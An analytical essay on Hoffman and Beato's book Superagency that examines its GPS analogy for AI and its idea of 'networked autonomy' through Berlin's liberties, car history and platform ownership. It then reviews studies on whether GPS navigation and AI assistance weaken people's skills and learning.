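# Reid Hoffman's GPS analogy and "networked autonomy" in Superagency

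## The comparison of AI with GPS navigation

*Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* (January 2025) is a book by Reid Hoffman, the American entrepreneur and investor who co-founded LinkedIn, and Greg Beato, who writes about technology and culture. It argues that artificial intelligence will give people more control over their lives, provided that very many people get to use it directly. Much of the case rests on two ideas. The first is that an AI assistant such as ChatGPT helps people navigate information as satellite navigation helps them navigate roads. The second, which Hoffman and Beato call "networked autonomy", is that individual freedom can grow through shared technology and the common rules that make it work.

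Hoffman has financial interests in AI, which he lists in *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, an excerpt from the book's introduction. He has sat on Microsoft's board since 2017. He gave money to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when it started as a nonprofit in 2015, led the first investment round in its for-profit arm in 2019, and served on its board from 2019 to early 2023. He co-founded Inflection AI, which built an assistant called Pi, and has invested in other AI companies through the venture capital firm Greylock. In the week the book came out, he also launched Manas AI, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Embracing AI*, is meant to speed up the development of cancer drugs. Hoffman expects some readers to call his optimism hype meant to benefit his investments. He replies that he invests because he thinks AI can do people a great deal of good, that his work has let him watch the progress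 at first hand, and that he stays alert to dangers because he wants the technology to succeed. He may well be right about his motives, but an outsider can't check, and someone whose investments had biased his judgment could sincerely say the same. A reader does better to examine the argument step by step, keeping in mind that Hoffman's example of a tool that respects the user's freedom is ChatGPT.

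### Agency and Berlin's two liberties

The introduction defines agency as "our ability to make choices and exert influence on our lives". Hoffman's definition in an earlier blog post was slightly stricter, requiring *independent* choices and the ability to act on them. The introduction's definition is easier to satisfy because someone who accepts every suggestion on a screen is still making choices. Much of the critics' disagreement with the book is about whether those choices are independent.

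Superagency is Hoffman's word for what happens when very many people gain a powerful general-purpose technology and each also benefits from the others' use of it. His usual example is the car. Hoffman (2024), in *Don't fear AI*, points out that doctors who were early to drive cars could make more house calls in a day and cover more ground, which helped both them and their patients. He told the story again in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), a public conversation held two days after the book's release. In that version, the doctor can now visit a sick grandparent who cannot travel, so the grandparent benefits from the car without owning one. Beato explained on the podcast Keen On America that the agency in the book's title belongs to people. Readers may confuse the word with "AI agents", which are systems that carry out multi-step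 tasks and make the intermediate choices themselves.

Hoffman draws on Isaiah Berlin's 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* for the political side of his argument. Berlin distinguished negative liberty, which is freedom from interference by others, from positive liberty, which is the freedom to direct one's own life. Hoffman describes positive liberty as the freedom to take actions that help a person realise their full potential. A person with no money, no schooling and no idea where to go may have very little of it, even if nobody interferes with them. Hoffman thinks a society needs both kinds, and he counts public utilities, police and schools among the things that supply positive liberty.

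Berlin still distrusted positive liberty because rulers could use it to justify coercion. A ruler could claim to know what a wiser, more disciplined version of you wants, then describe forcing you to do it as setting you free. Hoffman restates the worry in terms of traffic, asking why society should trust people to manage their own improvement when they don't always stop at stop signs.

He also gives cases in which AI would make such control easy. One is a car that measures the driver's blood alcohol and will not start if it is above the legal limit. AI-equipped cameras and sensors would confirm that the breath is the driver's and not a passenger's. In another case, which already exists, the company that runs Madison Square Garden in New York uses facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms are suing it, even if they have valid tickets. Hoffman calls the extreme of this "perfect control",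 where a system enforces every rule every time and the individual has neither kind of liberty. He answers these cases with the GPS comparison.

### Where the comparison comes from

Hoffman and Beato first set out the comparison at length in "Informational GPS", one of twelve essays in *The Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford University collection on AI and democracy. Project Liberty Institute (2024), a partner in the project, launched the collection on 24 September 2024. Stanford Law School's *The Digitalist Papers* presents "Informational GPS" as a piece about governance that calls for broad, open access and for public participation in how AI develops. Hoffman and Beato use GPS in the essay largely as a policy precedent. In a passage quoted in a detailed summary by Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, they present GPS as proof of what can follow when government treats private entrepreneurs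 as "a strategic asset for achieving public good".

On 8 December 2024 Hoffman gave the annual Isaiah Berlin Lecture, *Reid Hoffman, 'Superagency': Empowering Humanity in the Age of AI*, at Hampstead Synagogue in London. The Times printed an edited version on 27 December. That version omits the satellites and the policy history, leaving a driver, an app and a left turn, which Hoffman uses to address Berlin's problem. Chapter 7 of the book, again called "Informational GPS", appeared a month later. Arango's (2025) review, *Superagency*, describes both strands in the chapter: GPS as a model of industry and government working together, and AI as a guide that helps people make sense of complex issues "without forcing our direction".

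The historical part of the analogy is mostly sound. GPS began as a US Department of Defense project. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time, and a receiver compares the signals from at least four satellites to work out its longitude, latitude, altitude and clock error. Civilians had used GPS since the 1980s, but the government deliberately made their signal less accurate, a practice known as Selective Availability. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, ended the practice from midnight on 1 May 2000 and promised civilian users up to ten times the accuracy, free of charge, anywhere in the world. An ambulance crew could now tell which side of a highway to go to. The military kept the ability to deny the signal region by region. Private firms did much of the later development, and cheaper receivers, then smartphones,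 turned the signal into spoken directions.

Hoffman and Beato put the economic benefit of GPS at about $1.4 trillion. The figure comes from *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research institute RTI International for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body. It is the estimated benefit to the American private sector from 1984 to 2017, in 2017 dollars, compared with a scenario in which firms kept using older positioning and timing systems. O'Connor and colleagues recommend treating it as a rough order of magnitude, with a range from $903 billion to $1.8 trillion.

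Wladawsky-Berger mistakenly attributes the whole $1.4 trillion to location-based services. In O'Connor and colleagues' breakdown, about half, $686 billion, comes from telecommunications, where networks use the satellites' clocks to stay synchronised. Another $325 billion comes from telematics, chiefly the dispatch and routing of commercial vehicles. Location services on phones and other personal devices, the part that resembles a person asking for directions, account for $216 billion, or roughly a sixth. The estimate is therefore good evidence that a free and reliable public signal lets private firms build valuable things. It is much weaker evidence that directions make people more autonomous, since synchronising a phone network doesn't affect anyone's ability to choose a route. About 90 per cent of the benefit arrived after 2010, a decade after Clinton's decision. This fits Hoffman's view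 that nobody can foresee what users and firms will do with a new technology, though it also means that the policy change needed wireless networks and cheap, powerful devices before it could produce benefits on this scale.

### The driver who goes straight

The argument about agency doesn't depend on the trillion-dollar economic figure. A driver picks a destination. The app has better information about the roads and traffic, so it works out a route and gives instructions one turn at a time, which the driver is free to ignore. In Hoffman's illustration, the app tells the driver to turn left, but the driver goes straight on, and the app works out a new route to the same destination. The driver has gained information without losing any options, and therefore has more agency by the book's definition.

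Hoffman then replaces the navigation app with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce language, like the one behind ChatGPT. The user says what they want to learn or get done, and the LLM produces guidance that the user can follow, ignore or redirect with a new instruction. On this reasoning, if GPS navigation increases agency, an LLM should too. Superagency is the result when millions of users gain agency this way and each also benefits from what the others can now do.

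Both of Berlin's liberties seem to benefit. Nobody compels the user to take the advice, which protects negative liberty, and the advice helps people do things they could not otherwise have done, which serves positive liberty as Hoffman defines it. The danger Berlin described requires somebody who sets your goal for you and has the power to hold you to it, but here the user sets the goal and the tool has no such power. Hoffman finds the same idea in a 2015 post by two of OpenAI's founders, who wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and to be spread as widely as possible.

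This is a good answer to the worry about coercion. A car that won't start coerces the driver and an app that reroutes does not, which is the distinction Berlin cared about, even if both sit in the same dashboard. But the driver's freedom to go straight depends as much on the conditions under which the app is used as on the app itself. A delivery driver whose employer monitors the route has the same app but much less freedom to ignore it. Hoffman partly concedes this when he predicts that controls like the alcohol sensor will arrive first through terms of service and contracts, in delivery trucks and rental cars or in return for an insurance discount, and only later, if ever, through public law. An insurer or employer could also make it compulsory to follow an LLM's advice.

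The premise that the driver gives up no option is also weaker over time than on a single trip. Ships once used Loran, a land-based radio system that the United States switched off in favour of GPS. O’Connor and colleagues estimate that maritime users historically gained almost nothing from GPS, because the older systems had served them well enough, but expect a long GPS outage to hurt those users badly. They estimate the loss to the whole economy at $1 billion a day. Each captain who switched to GPS was free to refuse it, but after enough of them had switched, the alternative disappeared, and individual skills may disappear in the same way.

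Hoffman's reading of Berlin has a further difficulty. Better guidance obviously adds to positive liberty if that means realising one's potential. If it means directing one's own life, the effect of guidance depends on how much of the directing the user still does. The left-turn example can't settle that, because a driver who wants to reach an address usually doesn't care who plans the route. People care much more about who does the planning when it concerns a career or an illness.

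### What Hoffman and Beato concede

Superagency acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. As Wladawsky-Berger reports, the book contrasts GPS's objective data, coordinates and timestamps that are the same for every user, with the language that LLMs process and generate, which depends on context and is partly subjective. It describes each LLM as having its own "information planet", made up of the underlying model, its size and the text it was trained on. Two assistants may give different answers to the same question, and the user has no coordinate to check them against, whereas two GPS receivers on the same street corner will agree to within a few metres.

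The concession is bigger than it looks, because "GPS" covers two things. Satellite signals let a receiver calculate its position and the time, while private mapping software recommends a route by ranking the options on some standard, usually the shortest time. That ranking has always involved judgment, and two navigation apps can disagree about the best route as readily as two chatbots can about a paragraph. But the apps' directions can be checked against a position fix that is the same for everybody. An LLM resembles the route planner, but has no equally reliable reference to check its answers against. It helps when an assistant searches the web and cites its sources, but the user then has to read them.

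A driver who types a hospital's address into a GPS has stated the whole goal unambiguously. That evening, the same person might ask an AI assistant to explain a parent's diagnosis, which Hoffman lists among the things people do with ChatGPT. The question "my mother has atrial fibrillation, what does that mean?" may come from a wish to understand the condition, to know whether to fly home, to decide about blood thinners, or to hear that things will be all right. The user sets the goal in both cases, as Hoffman says, but the second goal is only half formed, and the assistant's reading of the question supplies some of the rest. An answer mostly about treatment, for example, turns the conversation to treatment.

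Alternatives are also easier to see with GPS than with an AI assistant. Many navigation apps show two or three routes with the travel time for each, and the driver has road signs and perhaps years of local knowledge. An assistant typically gives one connected answer. It may mention that doctors treat the condition in several ways, and the user can ask for the alternatives, much as a driver can go straight despite an instruction to turn. But the driver has a reason to go straight, such as knowing that a street always floods. Someone who first heard of atrial fibrillation that afternoon has no comparable knowledge and may not know which alternative to ask about.

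A driver usually discovers a navigation mistake within the hour, when the bridge is closed or the hospital isn't there, even if the app never registers the error. A wrong sentence from an AI about a drug interaction reads just like a right one, so the user may learn of the mistake only when a doctor contradicts it or the patient falls ill, or may never learn of it. The GPS analogy is weakest here, because the freedom to correct a mistake is of little use to someone who can't tell that there is one.

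The assistant can still help the worried son or daughter. It is fair to compare it with what they would otherwise have had, and at the Council on Foreign Relations Hoffman emphasized the people who have no doctor to ask at eleven on a Friday night. An unhurried explanation that is usually right, and that prompts better questions for the cardiologist on Monday, can give someone more say in what happens to their parent. How often it does so depends on the assistant's accuracy and users' habits, which can't be judged from the comparison with GPS.

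A guide can also lead people to a destination other than the one they chose. In *The Faulty GPS*, Williams (2018) used the same comparison years before Hoffman, but for the opposite purpose. He imagined a GPS that keeps taking its owner to the wrong place and wondered why people tolerate the equivalent from their information technology.

Hoffman and Beato worry instead about tools that work well. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, they warn that as models become more accurate and less biased, people will find them more authoritative and "begin to cede more and more of our decision-making" to them, or others will cede those decisions for them, often without their consent or even their knowledge. This worry is in tension with the left-turn argument, which depends on users staying willing to overrule the tool, because each improvement gives them less reason to do so. Hoffman and Beato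 propose designing for individual agency and putting the tools directly into people's hands. They add that for more than twenty years the main story of GPS has been its benefits, not its failures.

That remedy suits an AI agent less well than a chatbot, which hands control back to the user after every answer. The week the book came out, Hoffman told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that on his own laptop, one agent takes his request, passes parts of it to other agents, collects their feedback and puts the results together. He still chooses the destination and can reject what comes back, but the agents make most of the turns in between without him.

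## Networked autonomy and the claim that shared technology enlarges freedom

The GPS comparison is about one person using one tool, while Chapter 9 of *Superagency*, "Networked Autonomy", is about that person's freedom once everyone else has the tool too. According to a summary that raybould posted online, which the AI model Claude generated from a reader's Kindle highlights, the chapter's thesis is that individual freedom and social good reinforce each other. This account is second-hand, but it fits Hoffman's Berlin lecture, where he sets out most of the reasoning.

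### How the argument runs

Hoffman told his London audience that politics, history and above all technology keep changing what freedom means, although people think of it as timeless and picture it as Magna Carta or the Liberty Bell. Since older technologies shaped our present idea of freedom, a new one often looks like a threat to it. A villager who could never visit a town thirty miles away and be home for dinner probably didn't think of that as a lack of liberty, though someone who lost their car today might. This is plausible as history, but it doesn't show that the changes are improvements. People can also get used to having less of something, such as privacy, and stop counting it as part of freedom.

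The next step is superagency, in which people gain from others' use of a tool as well as from their own. Besides the doctor with a car, Hoffman mentions the early web. It let anyone publish an essay or a piece of shareware to the whole world, and because millions did, the same people could also find far more to read and use. Hoffman expects the same of AI. A teacher who uses it to tailor lessons, for instance, helps every pupil in the class.

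These benefits depend on things that no single user can supply. The doctor needs roads, and needs other drivers to keep to their side. Hoffman's 2015 essay *Driving in the Networked Age* lists what early cars required, including stop signs, traffic signals, speed limits, crosswalks and more police. According to Sarah Cupitt's Goodreads notes on *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato suggest counterparts for AI, including licences for access to powerful models, records of where data came from, which could help expose deepfakes, and identity checks against impersonation and fraud.

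Some constraints therefore enlarge freedom. A red light stops a driver from crossing, but a minute later it stops the cross traffic, so everyone can cross on green without inching up to the junction and hoping for a gap. In Berlin's terms, each driver gives up a little negative liberty and gains more of what Hoffman calls positive liberty.

The argument is strongest for rules like this, where the people who give something up also benefit. Hoffman knows that many rules are different. He quotes Berlin's line that "freedom for the pike is death for the minnows" and concludes that no perfectly rational balance between the two exists, only compromises that put some limits on the pike and leave the minnows some risk. The pike gains nothing from such a compromise. An identity check on AI users resembles both kinds of rule. It protects nearly everyone from impersonators, but it may deter someone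 who wants to ask about a violent spouse anonymously. Hoffman and Beato would have to show for each rule that freedom and social good reinforce each other.

### Benkler's version from 2006

In *Individual Freedom*, a chapter of his 2006 book *The Wealth of Networks*, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler had already argued that networks can make individuals more autonomous. He notes that most people in rich countries now own the equipment they need to make and share information, so they can do more for themselves. He argues that they also depend less on the owners of communication systems, because alternatives that nobody owns exist alongside the commercial ones. And they come across a greater variety of information, which shows them more ways to live and gives them better grounds for judging their own.

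One of Benkler's examples is Rory Cejas, a 26-year-old Miami firefighter who made a twenty-minute film in the style of *Star Wars* in 2003. Cejas used a camcorder and ordinary computer software, and recruited his wife, his brother and a friend. Benkler doesn't expect many people to enjoy the film, but he argues that Cejas had moved from watching a screen to making something to show on it, without needing anyone's permission, and that this would not have been a realistic ambition before digital tools.

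Benkler is more careful than Hoffman about what autonomy means. Some philosophers think we should treat everyone as capable of free choice and not measure how much of it they exercise, because measuring invites officials to "improve" people. Benkler takes this danger seriously but thinks such a formal conception of autonomy is too blunt to show how laws and technologies affect people's lives. He asks how far people can shape their own lives, and how far their circumstances let others manipulate them. For this purpose, he thinks it doesn't matter whether a constraint comes from a government or a company.

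By that test, an LLM does well in letting a person with no training write a program, much as the camcorder let Cejas make a film, and it can introduce people to options they had never heard of. But it leaves them more dependent. Cejas owned his camcorder, whereas a ChatGPT user always relies on OpenAI's servers and is subject to its prices and rules. Shortform, a book-summary service, reports that Hoffman and Beato are enthusiastic about the "private commons", their term for privately operated platforms that become more valuable as more people contribute, and gives Wikipedia and LinkedIn as examples. Benkler's argument is a reason to distinguish between them, since anyone may copy Wikipedia's articles and start a rival encyclopedia, but LinkedIn's members can't take the network with them. A language model that people could download and run on their own machines would come closer to what Benkler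 had in mind.

### Perfect control

Hoffman doesn't think more rules always mean more freedom, and he draws the line at "perfect control", where machines enforce every rule every time. In the lecture he moves from a car that won't start for a drunk driver to automatic fines for jaywalking, noise and dogs off the leash. This behavior is already illegal, yet he expects many listeners to share his sense that a society run this way would be "absurd, intolerable, even inhumane". He notes that US legislation could require alcohol detection in all new cars as early as 2026, though he doubts it will happen that quickly.

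On pages 170 to 174, Hoffman and Beato explain why fully enforcing even existing laws would be so objectionable. *AI Optimism, Agency and the Social Contract* (2026), a reader's review, quotes this discussion at some length. They argue that "almost all laws are largely dependent on your voluntary decision to comply", and that the police are only one part of a social order that rests mostly on cooperation, trust and shared norms. A driver who waits at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning helps maintain that order. The locked car produces the same obedience without the driver deciding to comply. It also can't make an exception for a driver who is slightly over the limit and has a child who can't breathe, whereas a court could excuse the offence afterwards.

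The Madison Square Garden case is different. The lawyers whom face recognition kept out had broken no law, and the company had made the rule to serve its own interests in a dispute. A doorman with a folder of photographs could have enforced the same ban, but badly and at some expense. Face recognition made a petty rule cheap enough to apply to everyone who came through the door. The problem is who got to make the rule, and the importance of voluntary compliance doesn't explain that problem.

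Perfect enforcement can't be the whole problem, because cash machines always require a PIN and nobody minds. The identity checks that Hoffman and Beato suggest for AI would also have to be mandatory, since they would be pointless if users could refuse them. Their proposed rules of the road for AI therefore work more like the locked car than like a stop sign. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (2025), Ződi and Bódig doubt that control by software will replace law and expect a shifting balance between ways of guiding behaviour. If they are right, networked autonomy needs an account of which rules belong in software and who may put them there.

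### When a shared technology becomes compulsory

Hoffman's account of the car leaves out people who would rather not have one. *Coerced Freedom*, McArthur's essay about cars for the Public Intellectuals Project, doesn't discuss Hoffman or AI, but it argues that people in a town built around driving must drive or risk being unable to get about. Roads take up space that other travellers mostly can't use. Suburbs put homes far from shops and jobs, and spending on roads leaves less money for buses and pavements. Each of these changes makes it harder to live without a car, even though no law requires anyone to buy one.

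The car didn't have to go from a luxury to a necessity. The writer Paris Marx, in a book reviewed by boundary 2, blames policies that favoured cars over walking and streetcars. *Automobility, Autonomy, and Communication* (Bassett and Jones, 2019) includes a bleaker description, in which the car gave early drivers independence, then became a mixed blessing, and finally tied drivers to an "intelligent transport system" that took over part of their agency.

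This is a serious difficulty for networked autonomy because the same mechanism produces the benefit and the harm. Other people's cars brought the doctor to the patient's door but also took riders from the streetcar. Even house calls became rare in the United States, for several reasons, and a patient who can't drive now has to find another way to reach the doctor. Hoffman says in the lecture that outsiders should neither prohibit nor mandate the use of AI tools, but people in towns built for cars came to need a car without any mandate.

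AI could become compulsory in the same way. One of Hoffman's examples of empowerment is using ChatGPT to adapt a CV to dozens of job advertisements. The first applicant to do this has an advantage, but once most applicants do it, employers receive many more applications and have more reason to sort them by machine. Someone who writes two careful letters a week may then have to use AI too, just to be noticed. Cupitt's notes also mention South Korea's plan to bring about 1,500 public services into a single AI-powered portal, which would tell citizens about benefits they qualify for. The portal would help people who never knew what they could claim, but it would do much less for someone who can't use it if the government closed the offices it replaced.

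Hoffman and Beato come close to making this objection themselves. In a passage that another Goodreads reviewer quotes, they warn that people's "relative agency" will decline if their country gives them fewer chances to develop themselves and get ahead at work. If agency is relative, other people's adoption of a technology can reduce your agency unless you adopt it too.

None of this shows that shared technology reduces freedom overall. A reluctant driver in a town built around cars may still reach more places than a villager could in 1890, and McArthur says that cars themselves aren't the problem. But any assessment of overall freedom has to include people who can't or won't use the technology, and their freedom depends on continued funding for alternatives such as buses.

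### Who owns the shared technology

The gains from AI, and the power it brings, could also go mainly to a few owners. Reviewers raise this objection to the book as a whole, not to networked autonomy specifically. People Matters' *Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?* finds little analysis in the book of how AI might concentrate wealth and power. On Goodreads, Nelson Zagalo complains that the agency AI amplifies today belongs to people who already have it. Hoffman acknowledges in the introduction that some people expect "a tiny cabal of techno-elites" to capture whatever benefits there are, and his remedy is equitable, hands-on access for billions of people.

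Hoffman gave a more concrete example in an April 2025 podcast interview on Tech Stuff's *The Story*, saying that Tim Cook, who was then running Apple, had the same iPhone as an Uber driver. He granted that Cook was much richer and more powerful, but said that a product made for hundreds of millions of people still improves life across society. The argument has considerable merit, because a company that wants a mass market has to make something ordinary people can afford, and the driver's phone does things that no amount of money could have bought in 1990.

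Still, sharing a device doesn't mean sharing control over it. Uber offers rides and sets the terms through an app on the driver's iPhone, and owning the same phone as Cook gives the driver no say in those terms. The example may also apply less well to AI than to phones. Cook can't buy a vastly better iPhone, but AI companies charge more for heavier use and more capable models. A firm that can pay for a thousand agents at once will get more out of the same system than a driver with a free account.

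Hoffman and Beato also argue, according to Shortform's summary, that heavy regulation would itself concentrate power, because large corporations can afford compliance and small firms and academic researchers often can't. That is a fair argument against some rules, but markets can also become concentrated without regulation. A platform that improves as more people join is hard for a newcomer to challenge, and Hoffman's author biography describes him as an investor in businesses with such "network effects". Chatbots may have weaker network effects than LinkedIn, since a user can open a rival's website in a minute. Concentration is therefore less certain than the critics suggest, though broad access alone won't determine whether it happens.

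### The 2015 case against human drivers

Hoffman applied an idea very like networked autonomy to cars ten years before *Superagency*. In *Driving in the Networked Age* he predicted that each self-driving car would learn from the experience of all the others. Passengers would keep the flexibility of a car, and traffic would become cooperative. To get there sooner, Hoffman favoured "prohibiting human-driven cars in many contexts". He would still let people drive for pleasure on race tracks or remote roads, but he considered driving on a public street "a licensable privilege" rather than a natural or constitutional right. He suggested that Detroit could ban traditional cars from its streets.

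His case was strong. About 33,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and human error accounted for more than 90 per cent of accidents. He cited an estimate by the Eno Center for Transportation, a Washington think tank, that the United States would save 21,700 lives a year if nine in ten vehicles drove themselves, and asked why anyone would stop at nine in ten. Mixed traffic might be more dangerous for a while, which was another reason to separate self-driving cars from those driven by people. He expected the public to demand the bans eventually. He wanted public processes to set the rules for the cars' software, with limits on what police could do with it.

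The essay is hard to reconcile with the later worry about perfect control. A car that won't start for a drunk driver stops someone who is breaking the law, while the ban would stop sober drivers from driving too. Hoffman also wanted the law to set how the cars' algorithms behave. Cars built to follow such rules would leave very little room for the voluntary compliance that he and Beato later described as the basis of law.

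Hoffman could answer that the freedom worth protecting is the freedom to go where you like, which a passenger keeps. A self-driving car would give much more of that freedom to someone who is blind or too old to drive. Matthew Crawford, the author of *Why We Drive*, would disagree because he values driving itself. Daramus (2021), in *Book Review*, explains that Crawford sees driving as an exercise of skill and judgment in which people negotiate their freedom with others on the road. The New Atlantis' *The End of History and the Fast Man* reports his view that self-driving cars will bring more captivity. Crawford is arguing about cars, not Hoffman's metaphors, but his objection applies directly to the ban. In 2015 Hoffman wrote of the move to driverless cars that the destination, not the journey, was the reward. The driver in his Berlin lecture can hear "turn left" and go straight on only because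 the car still has a steering wheel.

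## Whether reliance on AI weakens skill and judgment

Someone who rides in a self-driving car gets where they wanted to go but gets no practice at driving. Tim Requarth, who writes about neuroscience and AI, distinguishes between tools that amplify an ability and tools that replace it in The Third Hemisphere's *Silicon Valley's Mythology of Human Amplification*. A bicycle takes you further than walking, but you have to pedal, and you get fitter. A steam train takes you further still, but you only sit. Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind, whereas today's Silicon Valley executives prefer to compare AI to a steam engine. Requarth thinks they consider only how much the tool gets done and ignore its effect on the person using it.

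Requarth names Hoffman, whom he wrongly calls LinkedIn's CEO, but objects to his phrase "steam engine of the mind", not to the GPS chapter of *Superagency*. His essay discusses GPS at length without mentioning Hoffman's GPS analogy. The criticism readily applies to that analogy too, because Hoffman (2023) paired the two images in *We must shape the AI tools that will in turn shape us*, calling AI "a steam engine of the mind; a cognitive GPS".

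Caulfield (2025) also compares AI to GPS, though without referring to Hoffman, in *AI Is Not Your Friend*, an Atlantic article mostly about chatbots that flatter their users. He says people can follow turn-by-turn directions in a new city for years and never learn its layout. He grants that this may be acceptable for driving, since reading a map at the wheel is dangerous, but he thinks it is a bad tradeoff for information, where people need to see what experts agree on and what they dispute. He would rather have an AI present the views of identifiable people, with links, than its own opinion.

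Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to a tool. Much of it is harmless. Forgetting friends' phone numbers, for example, doesn't make anyone less free. Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work. It matters most to Hoffman's argument when people need the skill to judge the tool's advice, because without it they can still refuse a suggested route but have little basis for doing so.

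### What GPS does to people's sense of place

Requarth's most vivid example comes from *Satellite Culture* (Aporta and Higgs, 2005), a study of Inuit hunters in Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic. The hunters spent years learning to find their way by snowdrifts, tides, animal movements and thousands of place names. After GPS units arrived in the mid-1990s, Aporta and Higgs wrote, someone could travel successfully "knowing nothing about navigation and very little about the environment". Requarth retells the story of a search party that was following its GPS through a blizzard, straight towards pressure ridges and dangerous ice, until an elder took over and steered by the wind and the drifts. Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?* reports that Aporta heard about the rescue from an elder named Alianakuluk.

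The story shows clearly what GPS leaves out even when it gives the correct position. But fieldwork in one community can't isolate the effect of GPS, and by Requarth's own account, snowmobiles had already replaced the slow dog-sled journeys on which older hunters taught younger ones.

Requarth then says that when people followed GPS directions in a brain-imaging study, the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, "went quiet". In *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017) took 24 people on a two-hour tour of Soho in London and scanned their brains the next day while they watched ten films of walks through the area. In five films, the participants had to work out the way at each junction. In the other five, they followed on-screen instructions, not GPS, that told them which button to press. When participants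 found their own way, activity in part of the right hippocampus tracked the change in the number of onward streets as they entered a new street. Javadi and colleagues found no such relationship when participants followed instructions. Since the same people did both tasks, this is decent evidence that being told where to go changes what the brain does at that moment, but the experiment didn't test whether anybody's memory got worse.

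As evidence of lasting harm, Requarth cites Dahmani and Bohbot's *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020) and says that GPS use caused drivers' spatial memory to decline. Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 young, regular drivers in Montreal on virtual mazes. Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did somewhat worse on several measures, with correlations of around −0.2 on a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, but no differently on others. Among the 13 drivers who returned three years later, heavier GPS use went with a steeper decline on some tests. The correlation on one test was −0.68, but with so few people the plausible range was −0.91 to −0.10.

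These drivers chose how much to use GPS, so people with a weak spatial memory may have relied on it more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this explanation because the heavy users hadn't rated their own sense of direction any lower. But the ratings don't seem to be a good guide to ability. In the same study, people who rated themselves highly learned one of the mazes faster but then did worse on its test of spatial memory.

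Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. GPS use had a correlation of −0.18 with knowledge of the environment and −0.25 with sense of direction, accounting for roughly 3 and 6 per cent of the differences between people. They found no significant effect on wayfinding, which is choosing and following a route. Requarth reports the two negative results correctly but leaves out the third. He also doesn't mention that the experiments had mixed results. Of six experiments that had people use GPS and then tested their knowledge of the area, two found that it hurt, two that it helped and two that it made no difference. The consistently negative results came from studies that asked people how much they used GPS. Miola and colleagues judged 69 per cent of the studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias. PsyPost quotes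 their suggestion that weaker navigators may be more prone to rely on devices.

Some GPS use also looks more like Hoffman's driver than Requarth's passenger. The 249 participants in *How is GPS used?* said they used it most often to check traffic and travel times, and less in places they already knew. People who follow a blue dot plausibly learn less about the streets they pass through, but the case that GPS permanently damages their ability to navigate is weak.

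### Experiments on learning with AI

The evidence on AI is better, because researchers have randomly assigned people to work with or without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two coding tasks that required Trio, a Python programming library none of them had used. Half had a chatbot that could write the entire solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group did clearly worse on the quiz, especially on questions about finding errors in code, and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the work through an Anthropic fellowship, so the finding goes against their sponsor's commercial interest.

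The paper reports a 17 per cent difference, and Requarth writes that the AI group scored "17 percent lower", but the figure is in percentage points. Anthropic gives the averages as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. Requarth also says the developers "lost" comprehension within an hour, but they had never known the library and simply learned less of it than the group without AI.

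Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
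| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people in the top three rows learned roughly as much as those without AI, or more. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish a causal link. Still, the table complicates Requarth's distinction, because the same assistant replaced one programmer's effort and supported another's. He acknowledges the six patterns in a footnote and doubts that people would choose tools designed to make them think.

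Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of self-selection in a larger trial, which Fan (2026) describes in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. They randomly assigned about a thousand high-school mathematics students to practise with a plain GPT-4 tutor, a guarded version that gave hints instead of solutions, or no AI. The plain tutor improved practice scores by 48 per cent, but its students then scored 17 per cent lower than the control group in an exam without it. The guarded tutor improved practice scores by 127 per cent, and its students did neither detectably better nor detectably worse than the control group in the exam. High practice scores in a product's advertising therefore may not mean that students learned more. Both tutors used the same underlying model, so any company that offers a plain tutor could offer a guarded one.

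AI can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test taken without it. A single study session raised the scores of students without AI by about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, and access to AI added about another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller gain remained a week later. Some students broke the test's rules, and excluding them lowers the estimate, to as little as 0.15 standard deviations by one method. According to Fan, most of the benefit went to students who had the AI explain things, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

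Few studies follow people for longer. Fan cites one by Barcaui (2025), in which students who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. Fan concludes that no result in the literature yet supports a claim about the general population in either direction, because the studies that can identify an effect are small and the companies with millions of conversations don't know what their users learned.

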